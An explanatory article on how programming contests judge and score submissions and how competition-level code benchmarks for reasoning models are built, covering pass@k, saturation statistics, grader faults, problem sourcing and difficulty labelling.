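# Competition-level coding benchmarks for reasoning models: why they are needed and how they are built

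## How programming contests and code benchmarks work

In competitive programming, contestants write programs that solve algorithmic problems within set limits. An algorithmic problem is a precise question about data, such as the shortest route between two points of a network. A contestant has to find a method that answers it and then turn the method into working code. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university students, traces its roots to 1970. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, and websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder run contests all year that anyone can enter. An online judge compiles each submitted program, runs it on tests and reports a verdict, such as "accepted" or "wrong answer".

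Since about 2021, researchers have also given contest problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model reads the same problem statement as a student and writes a program, which goes through much the same judging. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes competitive programming as a key test of how well such models reason.

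### What a contest problem contains

Take a problem small enough to hold in the head. Given n integers and a number K, count the pairs whose sum is at most K. The first line of the input holds n and K, and the second line holds the integers. The constraints say that n lies between 1 and 200,000, each integer between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and K between 1 and 2,000,000,000. A pair means two different positions in the list, in either order, so two equal numbers still make a pair. The program has 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory for each test. The statement ends with a sample:

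```
Input
3 5
1 4 3

Output
2
```

The pairs 1 + 4 and 1 + 3 stay within 5, and 4 + 3 does not, so the answer is 2.

Experienced contestants read the constraints as closely as the question. With n at 200,000 there are 19,999,900,000 pairs, so a program that tries each one will take far longer than two seconds. If every pair qualifies, the answer is nearly 20 billion, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit integer variable, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. When n = 1, no pairs exist and the correct output is 0. The sample shows the format and clarifies the question but doesn't reveal any of these problems, and many wrong programs pass it. IOI similarly warns in its grading system notes that an input line that seems to list several values may hold one or none.

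Contestants don't see the hidden tests, which are the inputs the judge uses for marking, each with its own correct answer or some way to recognise one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, describe the programs used with these tests. A generator produces the inputs: every small case, random large ones, and cases designed to make inefficient algorithms run slowly. A validator rejects any input that breaks the stated constraints, since a correct program may crash on data it wasn't written to handle. A checker compares the contestant's output with that of a reference solution. Checking is easy for pair counting because only one number is right. According to Zhou and colleagues, the harder work for a problem setter is choosing constraints and edge cases that rule out shortcuts.

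### One submission, from upload to verdict

Suppose a contestant writes the obvious program, which tries every pair, and uploads it. The judge first compiles it, turning the source text into a form the machine can run. Contests fix the compiler and its settings in advance. IOI's 2026 rules allow only C++ and limit compilation to ten seconds, while ICPC also allows Java, C, Kotlin and Python. If compilation fails, the judge stops and reports a compilation error.

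Next, the judge runs the program in a sandbox, which prevents it from reaching the network or disturbing other files. ICPC uses a dedicated judging machine that is as similar as possible to the contestants' machines. Its memory limit covers the whole program, including the interpreter that a Python program needs. On most sites, the program reads the test and prints its answer as plain text. At IOI, contestants instead write functions that the organisers' code calls.

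To pass a test under Codeforces' formal rules, a program must end normally (with return code 0), stay within the time and memory limits, and print the correct answer. The judge runs the tests one after another. The try-every-pair program passes the small tests but takes too long on one with 200,000 numbers, so the judge reports "time limit exceeded".

The contestant then finds a faster method that sorts the list first, but keeps the running count in a 32-bit variable. This version is fast enough but gets "wrong answer" on the test where all 20 billion pairs qualify, because the count overflows. A third submission with a larger variable passes every test and gets "accepted".

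Contests differ in how much feedback they give on a failed submission. Codeforces gives the verdict and the number of the first failed test. ICPC gives only the kind of failure. IOI reports the points earned on each part of the problem and, for an unsolved part, the reason for failure on one test, but never the test data. More feedback makes it easier for a contestant or a model to repair a program.

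### How the main contests keep score

Codeforces has two scoring systems, which the user djm03178 sets out in a tutorial. In the harder rounds each problem starts with a fixed number of points and loses value by the minute. A problem worth x points at the start of a round of d minutes, solved in minute t after w wrong submissions, earns

$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right).$$

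A 500-point problem in a two-hour round, solved after 30 minutes and one failed attempt, earns 390 points, after deductions of 60 for time and 50 for the failed attempt. A correct solution earns at least 150 points, however late it is. During these rounds the judge runs only a subset of the tests, called "pretests". It runs the full set after the round ends, and some solutions that passed the pretests then fail. Contestants who have locked in a solution can also read those of rivals in the same group and submit an input meant to break one, which Codeforces calls a hack. They gain 100 points for a successful hack and lose 50 for a failed one.

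The easier Codeforces rounds use modified ICPC rules, followed by 12 hours of open hacking, when anyone may try to find an input that makes an accepted program fail. Codeforces announced a round with these rules as recently as February 2026.

AtCoder, a Japanese site, awards points that do not decrease over time. Its Regular Contest 227 lasted two hours and had six problems worth 400 to 800 points each. For the championship, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 900 to 2,500 points each, 8,300 in all. Time only breaks ties. The site takes the time when a contestant reached their final score and adds five minutes for each incorrect attempt.

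Under ICPC's rules for the 2026 World Finals, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. In recent years, teams have faced ten or more problems. Each problem counts as either solved or not solved. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and the lower total time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its first accepted submission, plus 20 penalty minutes for every earlier rejected submission, except those rejected for compilation errors. Unsolved problems add no time, regardless of the number of attempts.

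In the UK and Ireland contest of October 2026, part of the ICPC series, a team that solved more problems ranked above a faster one. University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science students take second place in UK & Ireland Programming Contest* reports that one Oxford team came second with 12 problems solved in 1,210 minutes. Two other Oxford teams solved 11 each, in 1,180 and 1,217 minutes, and came fifth and sixth.

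The formulas are similar but can give different totals for the same performance. A contestant who solves one problem at minute 20 and another at minute 50, with one wrong attempt at the second, gets 20 + 50 + 20 = 90 penalty minutes under ICPC's rules. The modified version on Codeforces adds only ten minutes for the wrong attempt, for a total of 80. AtCoder counts only the time of the last success and adds five minutes for the wrong attempt, for a total of 55.

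IOI contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. The organisers split every problem into subtasks, each with its own constraints and points. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and the contestant's score on the subtask is the best from any submission. In the worked example in IOI's rules, one submission earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, so the contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70 points.

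Partial credit of this sort changes which programs are worth writing. If pair counting appeared at IOI with 30 points for the cases where n is at most 2,000, the program that tries every pair would earn those points, since checking two million pairs takes almost no time. The same program would earn nothing at ICPC. IOI also allows 50 submissions per problem, at most one per minute until the last 15 minutes, and a failed submission has no penalty beyond using up one of the 50. The number of programs that a contestant or model may submit for one problem, called the submission budget, differs a good deal between contests and between benchmarks.

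ICPC and IOI both give gold medals to several top finishers, not only the winner. ICPC gives gold to the top four teams at a World Finals with up to 140 universities, and IOI gives it to about the top twelfth of contestants. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports nearly 400 contestants at IOI 2026, which implies about 33 golds. The winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, while Ficek and colleagues put the gold threshold at 361.12, so a gold-level score at IOI can be about 137 points below the best human result.

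### What a code benchmark is

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems with tests and a rule for scoring the results. A harness is the software that gives the model each problem, sets its tools and limits, and collects its program. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, unlike a contest, which happens once. This is convenient, but it also gives the problems time to leak.

Researchers used to grade a model's program by comparing its text with a reference solution instead of running tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that this works badly because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. In the pair-counting problem, for example, a program that looks for sums less than K instead of at most K can differ from a correct one by a single character, and it prints 1 on the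 sample.

Many of the models now evaluated with these tests are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The model uses this text to try out approaches and look for mistakes. When Ficek and colleagues trained one of their models on contest problems, single attempts ran to as many as 255,000 tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write.

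Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same problem put to the same model ten times can yield ten different programs, some right and some wrong. The usual score takes account of this. pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests, and pass@1 uses one program per problem. Drawing exactly k programs gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number N for each problem (200 in their experiments), count the c correct ones, and compute

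$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that k programs, drawn from the N without replacement, all fail. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the model writes ten programs for each, of which three are correct on the first problem and none on the second. For k = 1, the first problem scores 0.3 and the second 0, so pass@1 is 15%. For k = 5, the first problem scores 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, and the second still scores 0, so pass@5 is about 46%. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7⁵ for the first problem, is biased. It gives 0.83.

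The score rose from 15% to 46% only because the model had more tries. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, so a pass@k score is almost meaningless without k, the number of samples. They point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle who knows the tests choose the best of the k programs. A contest judge has a somewhat similar role for human contestants, but ICPC adds a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves, while pass@k has no penalty for wrong programs.

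Chen and colleagues released their 164 problems as HumanEval, in which the model completes a short Python function from a description and a few tests check whether it works. A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) added MBPP, 974 tasks meant for entry-level programmers, with three tests each and reference solutions averaging about seven lines. APPS, released in May 2021, shortly before HumanEval, had already collected 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, and most of its test problems ask for a whole program that reads input and prints output. Austin and colleagues deliberately avoided such problems because they suspected that contest statements obscure the algorithm a solver needs. Later benchmark builders sought out that difficulty. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) continues this history with CodeContests,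 which gathered problems, solutions and tests from Codeforces in March 2022, and LiveCodeBench, which followed in March 2024. LiveCodeBench took most of its problems from AtCoder and from LeetCode, a practice site for job interviews, and its maintainers added new ones every month so that models would be tested on problems they had not seen in training.

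## Why older code benchmarks stop separating strong models

By 2025 the best models could solve most of the problems in the older benchmarks. *AetherCode* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, reports that leading models score above 90% pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP, and above 80% on LiveCodeBench. It uses those scores to argue for its own, harder benchmark, and other contest benchmark papers made much the same case that year.

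Older code benchmarks stop separating strong models for three reasons. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink towards the size of chance variation. At the same time, a growing share of the remaining failures comes from faulty problems and tests. Finally, a high score on easy problems doesn't show whether a model is good at hard ones.

Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation. The definition of saturation doesn't use human scores, because models that all beat people may still differ from one another. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks the paper examined, 29 showed high or very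 high saturation.

### How big a gap has to be

Chen and colleagues could have written a different 164 problems for HumanEval, and any given model would have scored a little higher or lower on them. The standard error estimates the typical size of that wobble. For a pass rate p on n problems it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or about 2.3 percentage points. The same score on LiveCodeBench, which has about 1,000 problems, has a standard error of 0.95 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is roughly 85% to 95% on HumanEval and 88% to 92% on LiveCodeBench.

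A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. If the models were tested on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about √2 times that of a single score, or 3.3 points on HumanEval and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. On this assumption, if one model solves 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, a rival has to solve at least 158, ten more out of a possible 16, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

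The standard error also falls as scores rise, which might seem to rescue the benchmark. On HumanEval it is 3.9 points at a pass rate of 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 1.1 at 98%. But the room above the score shrinks faster. Measured in standard errors, the distance from p to a perfect score is

$$\frac{1-p}{\text{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-p)}{p}},$$

which for HumanEval comes to 12.8 at 50%, 4.3 at 90% and 1.8 at 98%. Once a model reaches 98%, even a rival with a perfect score isn't reliably better.

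### Comparing models on the same problems

In practice, models take the same problems, and this helps. A set that happens to be easy lifts both scores, so much of the luck disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the covariance is usually positive because models tend to fail on the same problems. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends it wherever practicable.

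When two models are scored pass-or-fail on the same n problems, the gap between them depends only on the problems that one solves and the other doesn't. If one model alone solves b problems and the other alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. If a rival to the earlier model with 148 correct answers solves the same 148 problems and six more, the difference is already significant in a paired test, because six wins to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

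crux-eval's *Eval Arena*, a 2024 project that compared thousands of pairs of models problem by problem, found that models of similar accuracy always disagreed on at least about 20 problems, and that the weaker model always solved some that the stronger one missed. With 20 disagreements, the stronger model has to win at least 15 to 5 for the difference to be statistically significant, which is a gap of ten problems. Across all its pairs, the project's threshold for a significant difference on HumanEval was 6.7 percentage points.

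Some of that disagreement comes from randomness in the models' output. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of problems. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to tell them apart, and a paired one needs about 8. Pairing and also averaging over many programs per problem reduces the gap needed to between 2 and 4 points, but averaging can't remove the data noise. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one program per problem is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score.

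Strong models score close together on LiveCodeBench. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page covering 143 model configurations, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% and xAI's Grok 4 fiftieth with 83.25%. The top fifty models are therefore within 7.3 points, and neighbouring places differ by about one and a half problems on average. An unpaired test can't separate the leader from about the next ten models, and Wang's rule of thumb can't separate it from the next three. OpenAI's GPT 5 Mini is 21st, ahead of the larger GPT 5 in 28th and the later GPT 5.5 in 35th. These three scores are within 1.3 points of each other, so the odd order may well be noise.

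Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. But the scores of the first- and fiftieth-ranked models are still almost five standard errors apart, so the benchmark can distinguish a leading model from a middling one.

How saturated it looks also depends on the measure. Akhtar and colleagues compute an index from the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by its standard error and called R:

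$$S = \exp(-R^2).$$

An index near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. The index counts n problems as only √n to stop huge benchmarks from dominating, so 1,000 problems count as about 32. Vals AI's top five scores then give an index of about 0.94, which is in the "very high" band. Counting all 1,000 problems in full lowers it to about 0.15, which is "low". In the paper's own sensitivity check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band after that change, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

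### What the last failures consist of

As models improve, a benchmark's own mistakes account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose 3% of the problems are broken in a way that makes every program fail. For a model with a 50% pass rate, these problems account for 6% of failures, which few people would notice. They account for 30% of failures at a 90% pass rate and 75% at a 96% pass rate.

All the older benchmarks contain some faulty problems. The Eval Arena project looked for MBPP problems on which better models did worse, and 7 of the 10 most suspicious turned out to be wrong or underspecified. One had a wrong reference answer, and three had an example that contradicted the instructions. These were the worst candidates, so they are a poor guide to the overall rate of faulty problems. An audit in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) confirmed a defect in the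 reference program for HumanEval problem 141.

LiveCodeBench's maintainers list 14 faulty problems in their errata, a little over 1% of the set. Two require solutions to interact with the judge program, which the benchmark doesn't support, and three have bad tests. The maintainers point out that such problems don't affect comparisons, since no model can solve them. The other nine do more harm because they have several valid answers and the benchmark accepts only one, so a correct program passes or fails depending on which valid answer it prints.

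*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much of the remaining gap comes from such faults. Gao and colleagues ran several models on the 100 latest hard problems of LiveCodeBench and, while reading transcripts, noticed two faults in the grading. Four of the 100 problems had several valid answers but only one stored output. The grader also fed input to programs through an imitation of the normal input stream, and one common way of reading a line from it returned the first line every time, so a correct program that read its input this way would usually fail. They repaired both faults and regraded the affected programs without running the models again. The table gives average scores over five runs, in percent, for four of the models.

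| Model | As first graded | Gain from repairing the input bug | Gain from accepting all valid answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 70.4 |

The gains from accepting all valid answers fit the argument. They are similar in points for every model, but they make up 24% of Fable 5's original failures, 9% of Terra's and 5% of Luna's. The effect of the input bug depended instead on coding style. Fable 5 never read input in the affected way and lost nothing, while the two OpenAI models lost 8 points or more. Fable 5's lead over Terra fell from 17.6 points to 9.6 after the repairs, so nearly half of the original lead came from grader errors.

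A bug like that could also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranks only 52nd on Vals AI's board, more than three points behind Terra, which costs about half as much. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues didn't test Sol and Vals AI runs its own implementation of the benchmark.

Known faults explain about a quarter of Fable 5's failures on these hard problems. Safety refusals, which occurred in 6 of 500 attempts, account for at most another 1.2 points. The remaining two thirds or so of the original gap may be real failures or may come from faults that nobody has found yet. Gao and colleagues regraded only the programs they had a specific reason to doubt. When they reran everything as a check, only 25 more out of 11,800 passed every test, but a rerun can't reveal a wrong answer key. Their figures also cover only the recent hard problems, and the rest of LiveCodeBench may have a different rate of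 faults.

Weak tests also let some wrong programs pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 programs that models had repaired and that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, and submitted them to LeetCode's own judge, which rejected four. The paper also cites a sample of 101 programs in which 6.5% of the passes were false. At the lower rate of about 2%, wrong programs would account for nearly two points of a model's 90% score, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place on Vals AI's leaderboard.

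Faults can also make a benchmark look more saturated than it is. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports an audit and repair of a scientific coding benchmark with 65 main test problems. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview were two problems apart before the repairs and eight apart afterwards. The model that originally ranked first came sixth after the repairs. So it's worth checking the old problems before writing harder ones. Repairs don't always widen the gap between two models, though, and those by Gao and colleagues show that it can also narrow.

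### Easy problems and claims about expertise

The third part of the argument would hold even for a benchmark with no faults and no noise. HumanEval's tasks are about as hard as sorting or reversing a list. A perfect score may reflect real mastery of such tasks, as Akhtar and colleagues allow, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve an olympiad problem. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the score more precise. With 100,000 of them, the standard error at 90% would be below 0.1 points, and the model's ability on olympiad problems would still be unknown. In the same way, adding more short lists to the pair-counting tests would never expose the program that tries every pair.

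The same models did much worse on harder problems. *OJBench* (Zhexu Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 232 problems from ICPC and China's national olympiad, and compared the results with scores from LiveCodeBench's public leaderboard. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 63.7% on LiveCodeBench and 33.3% on OJBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% and 38.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 56.6% and 26.0%. The LiveCodeBench figures cover only problems from January to May 2025. Its easy problems had already stopped separating the three models, which scored 97.8%, 100% and 100% on them.

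The comparison is loose because the LiveCodeBench entry for o4-mini is for its "low" reasoning setting, while the OJBench entry doesn't specify one. If o4-mini reasoned for longer on OJBench, the drop at equal settings would be larger than the figures suggest. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the result a rough estimate and say it can't establish how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Their comparison table also mistakenly lists Qwen3-235B's score on OJBench's hard problems as 1.07%, which is the score of a smaller Qwen3 model. Their main results list 4.27% for Qwen3-235B.

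The AetherCode results support the same conclusion. On its 456 problems from olympiads and university contests, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting solved 35.5%, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 10.5%. These results are for 2025 models, and by September 2026 o4-mini was 55th on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard. Still, they show that in 2025 a score above 80% on LiveCodeBench was not evidence that a model had mastered competitive programming. Measuring how far the models fell short of human experts requires the contestants' own results.

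### Why harder problems are not enough

In a paired comparison of two models, problems that both solve or both fail add nothing to b or c, the counts of problems that only one model solves. Adding a thousand problems with the same result for both models shrinks the gap between their scores and the standard error of that gap in nearly the same proportion, so the evidence about which model is better barely changes.

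The hard problems in *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did not separate the models at all. The benchmark has 790 recent contest problems, 132 of them classed as hard, and each of nine models wrote eight programs per problem. None of the 9,504 programs for the hard problems was accepted. On the medium problems the best model scored 2.62%, so nearly all the separation came from the easy problems, where scores ranged from 8.61% to 40.66%. AetherCode's "Extreme" tier, made up of 20 problems that no human contestant solved during the contest, separated models only slightly better. With four attempts at each problem, o4-mini succeeded 3 times out of 80, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded twice, and the other 11 models never succeeded.

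Yang and colleagues see the low scores as a strength because they leave room for future models. This is reasonable, since a tier that is stagnant in Akhtar and colleagues' terms may start to separate models once some of them improve, but until then it only lowers the headline score.

Sida Wang considers the objection that one success on a hard enough problem can be convincing by itself. If a model solves an important open problem, nobody complains that the sample size is one. Wang answers that models will almost always fail on a problem that hard, and an expected failure carries no information. Once models begin to solve a fair share of such problems, ordinary statistics apply again, and results on a small set are noisy.

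Contest sets are often small. On OJBench's 232 problems, the standard error of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is about 3.2 points, more than three times that of a 90% score on LiveCodeBench. Gemini's lead over o4-mini grew from 2.2 points on LiveCodeBench to 5.6 on OJBench, but the OJBench lead could easily be chance, because the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. When the models wrote C++ instead of Python, o4-mini led 46.1% to 44.3%.

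The number of problems also mattered more than their quality in the Eval Arena project. MBPP's problems were visibly worse than HumanEval's, but it had many more of them and showed much more clearly which models were stronger. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found less saturation in benchmarks with more problems. In 2024, the Eval Arena project singled out LiveCodeBench's large stock of hard problems and fairly even spread of difficulty, which meant that models at many levels differed in which problems they solved.

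A benchmark that Vals AI has retired still separates weaker models from stronger ones. On the 100 recent hard problems that Gao and colleagues used from it, corrected scores for a single attempt ranged from 26% for a small Qwen model to 90.4% for Claude Fable 5. But these problems no longer separate the top models, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is only two points behind Fable 5 and the standard error of each score on 100 problems is about three points.

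## Choosing the problems and keeping them unseen

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) ran short of hard problems partly because it excluded them. It took AtCoder problems only from the site's beginner contests and dropped any with a difficulty rating above 500. It used just nine Codeforces problems, all from the two easiest divisions. Excluding hard problems made sense in 2024, because GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of only 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants. But it limited what the benchmark could measure two years later.

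Every builder of a contest benchmark has to pick the contests, collect the statements and tests, filter out unusable problems, translate where necessary, label the difficulty and record the dates. The dates help show whether a model could have seen a problem during training.

### Picking the contests

The simplest source of problems is one large website. Quan and colleagues built CodeElo from 387 Codeforces problems from 54 contests held between 4 May and 4 November 2024. They left out the three contests from Division 1, the hardest division, because most models struggled with even the easiest problems there. Based on the averages they give for each division, this lowered the mean problem rating only from about 1780 to about 1740, but the excluded problems averaged 2533.

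Taking problems from a single site also limits the kinds of problems a benchmark can include. *AetherCode* points out that LeetCode problems often require one function instead of a complete program, and that Codeforces contests have five to seven problems in two or three hours, which leaves little room for problems that need long programs. It takes its own problems from olympiads and university contests around the world. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines problems from Codeforces, ICPC and IOI.

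For OJBench, Wang and colleagues chose problems from ICPC and NOI, China's national olympiad, partly because other benchmarks already used LeetCode, Codeforces and the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) uses only problems from IOI and the ICPC World Finals. These contests produce few problems a year, so its builders had to go back to 2010 to collect 235.

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on many olympiads over a short period. Of its 403 problems, 132 come from USACO and only 12 from IOI. Average difficulty ranges from 12 for the European Junior Olympiad to about 23 for several senior contests, on a 30-point scale.

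| Benchmark | Problems | Source | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | 387 | 54 Codeforces contests, May to November 2024 | Division 1 contests |
| OJBench | 232 | NOI (159) and ICPC (73) | Problems that need a checker |
| *Humanity's Last Code Exam* | 235 | ICPC World Finals 2011–2023 (146) and IOI 2010–2024 (89) | Problems with missing tests, interactive ICPC problems, output-only IOI problems |
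| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 | Codeforces, ICPC and IOI, before 25 April 2025 | LeetCode problems |
| *AetherCode* | 456 | Olympiads and university contests, January 2024 to May 2025 | Problems that depend on images |
| LiveOIBench | 403 | 72 contests from 14 olympiads, 2023–2025 | Output-only problems, problems whose official solution fails |

In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs. In an output-only problem, contestants submit output files instead of a program.

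### Collecting and translating the statements

Codeforces problems are web pages, which a script can download. Quan and colleagues give them to models in the original HTML. Olympiads and ICPC often publish statements only as PDF files, and formulas and tables easily break when software converts the files to text. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* tried several conversion tools for the ICPC problems, but none was satisfactory, so it copied the text by hand and then tidied it with ChatGPT. For *AetherCode*, people proofread every converted statement.

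Zou and colleagues relied more on automation. They converted the PDFs with a program, had Gemini 2.0 Flash correct the result, and inspected a sample of 40 statements. Four had conversion errors, mostly in tables within the sample input and output, and another 14 had small formatting faults such as wrong superscripts. They judged the errors harmless because GPT-5 fully solved three of the four affected problems and passed more than 70% of the tests on the fourth.

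That is reassuring about GPT-5, but a weaker model may not recover so easily. If a lost superscript turned the limit on n in the pair-counting problem from 2 × 10⁵ into 2 × 105, trying every pair would look fast enough. The sample is also small. Four errors in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 23%, or roughly 16 to 93 of the 403 problems.

Translation can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the NOI statements from Chinese, then checked the results by hand. Zou and colleagues avoided this step by choosing only contests that publish statements in English, but this can exclude a country's olympiad because of its language.

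### What filtering removes

Once the statements and tests are in place, builders usually run programs already known to be correct. Wang and colleagues used contestants' accepted submissions and removed any problem on which these failed. Zou and colleagues used official solutions and also checked that the subtask points added up to the right total. Where an official solution was missing or invalid, they used five full-scoring programs from LibreOJ, a public judge. This check finds tests that reject correct programs, but not tests that accept wrong ones.

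Other filters remove problems that are awkward to grade. Pair counting has a single right answer, but "Print any pair whose sum is at most K" may have billions, so the grader needs a checker. Checkers are often unavailable and some are hard to write, so Wang and colleagues dropped every problem that needs one. Jain and colleagues had the same policy for LiveCodeBench, but their filter missed the nine problems with several valid answers in the benchmark's errata.

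Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30% of Codeforces problems have no unique correct output. The share may be different at NOI and ICPC, but filtering out that many problems would also change the mix of problems left. Many of those removed would be "constructive" problems, which ask for an object that meets some conditions, such as an arrangement or a route. In LiveCodeBench Pro, 21% of problems have this label, and most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 had much lower ratings on them than on problems that call for a well-known data structure.

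Such a filter can change which model ranks first. Suppose 30% of a contest's problems need a checker. Model A solves 60% of the single-answer problems and 40% of the others, while model B solves 55% and 60%. Across all the problems, B leads by 56.5% to 54%. Once the filter removes the problems that need a checker, A leads by 60% to 55%, and readers can't tell from the published score that the filter changed the order.

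### Two ways to label difficulty

Codeforces gives every problem a rating on the same scale as its contestants. A problem rated 1800 is one that a contestant rated 1800 has a 50% chance of solving on first sight. If the chances follow the usual Elo curve, a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}.$$

A contestant rated 2200 would then solve the 1800 problem about 91% of the time, and one rated 1400 about 9% of the time. Codeforces calculates these ratings from contest results, so problems from different rounds can be compared.

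ICPC has no official difficulty ratings. For OJBench, Wang and colleagues therefore computed a score from each contest's results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accepted submissions}}{\text{total submissions}} \times \frac{\text{teams that tried the problem}}{\text{all teams}}.$$

A higher score means an easier problem. A problem counts as Easy at 0.4 or above, Hard at 0.1 or below, and Medium in between. Suppose 100 teams take part, 80 of them try a problem, and 60 of their 300 submissions are accepted. The score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the problem is Medium.

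The second factor is meant to use the teams' own judgement, since they tend to avoid problems that look hard. But the score also depends heavily on retries. If each team has at most one accepted submission, the score equals the share of all teams that solved the problem divided by the average number of submissions per team that tried it. In the example this is 0.6 / 3.75, or 0.16 again. If the same 80 teams had sent only 100 submissions, with the same 60 accepted, the score would have been 0.48 and the problem Easy. A problem that every team solves after an average of three submissions scores 0.33 and counts as Medium. The formula can therefore overrate the difficulty of a problem that has a simple idea but fiddly details.

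The score also depends on who took part. A problem that is Easy for World Finals teams could be Hard at a regional contest. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) ranks the problems within each contest by solve rate and splits them into thirds, so even an easy contest has a hardest third.

OJBench labels the difficulty of its NOI problems using votes, on a scale from 0 to 7, by people who solved them. Of its 117 Hard problems, 86 were chosen by vote and 31 by formula, and the two groups may not be equally hard. LiveOIBench also merges two scales, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to guess missing labels, and then divides the list into three parts of roughly equal size. The "Hard" label on Luogu, a Chinese practice site, converts to 16 points on LiveOIBench's scale, where the Easy group goes up to 17, so a problem labeled "Hard" on Luogu can be Easy in LiveOIBench.

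Tier names are hard to compare across benchmarks for the same reason. The Codeforces problems labeled Hard in LiveCodeBench have ratings between 1000 and 1300. In LiveCodeBench Pro, problems rated up to 2000 are Easy, and only those rated above 3000 are Hard.

All these labels measure difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models. In LiveCodeBench Pro, problems that use a segment tree, a standard data structure for queries about ranges of a list, average a difficulty rating of 2629. "Ad-hoc" problems, which fit no standard technique, average 1578. Yet OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on the segment-tree problems, while most of the models tested had ratings below 1500 on the ad-hoc ones.

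### How contest problems reach the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions. A model that has seen a solution may reproduce it from memory and get credit for solving the problem. Contest problems are especially prone to contamination because solutions, official explanations and discussions appear online soon after a contest.

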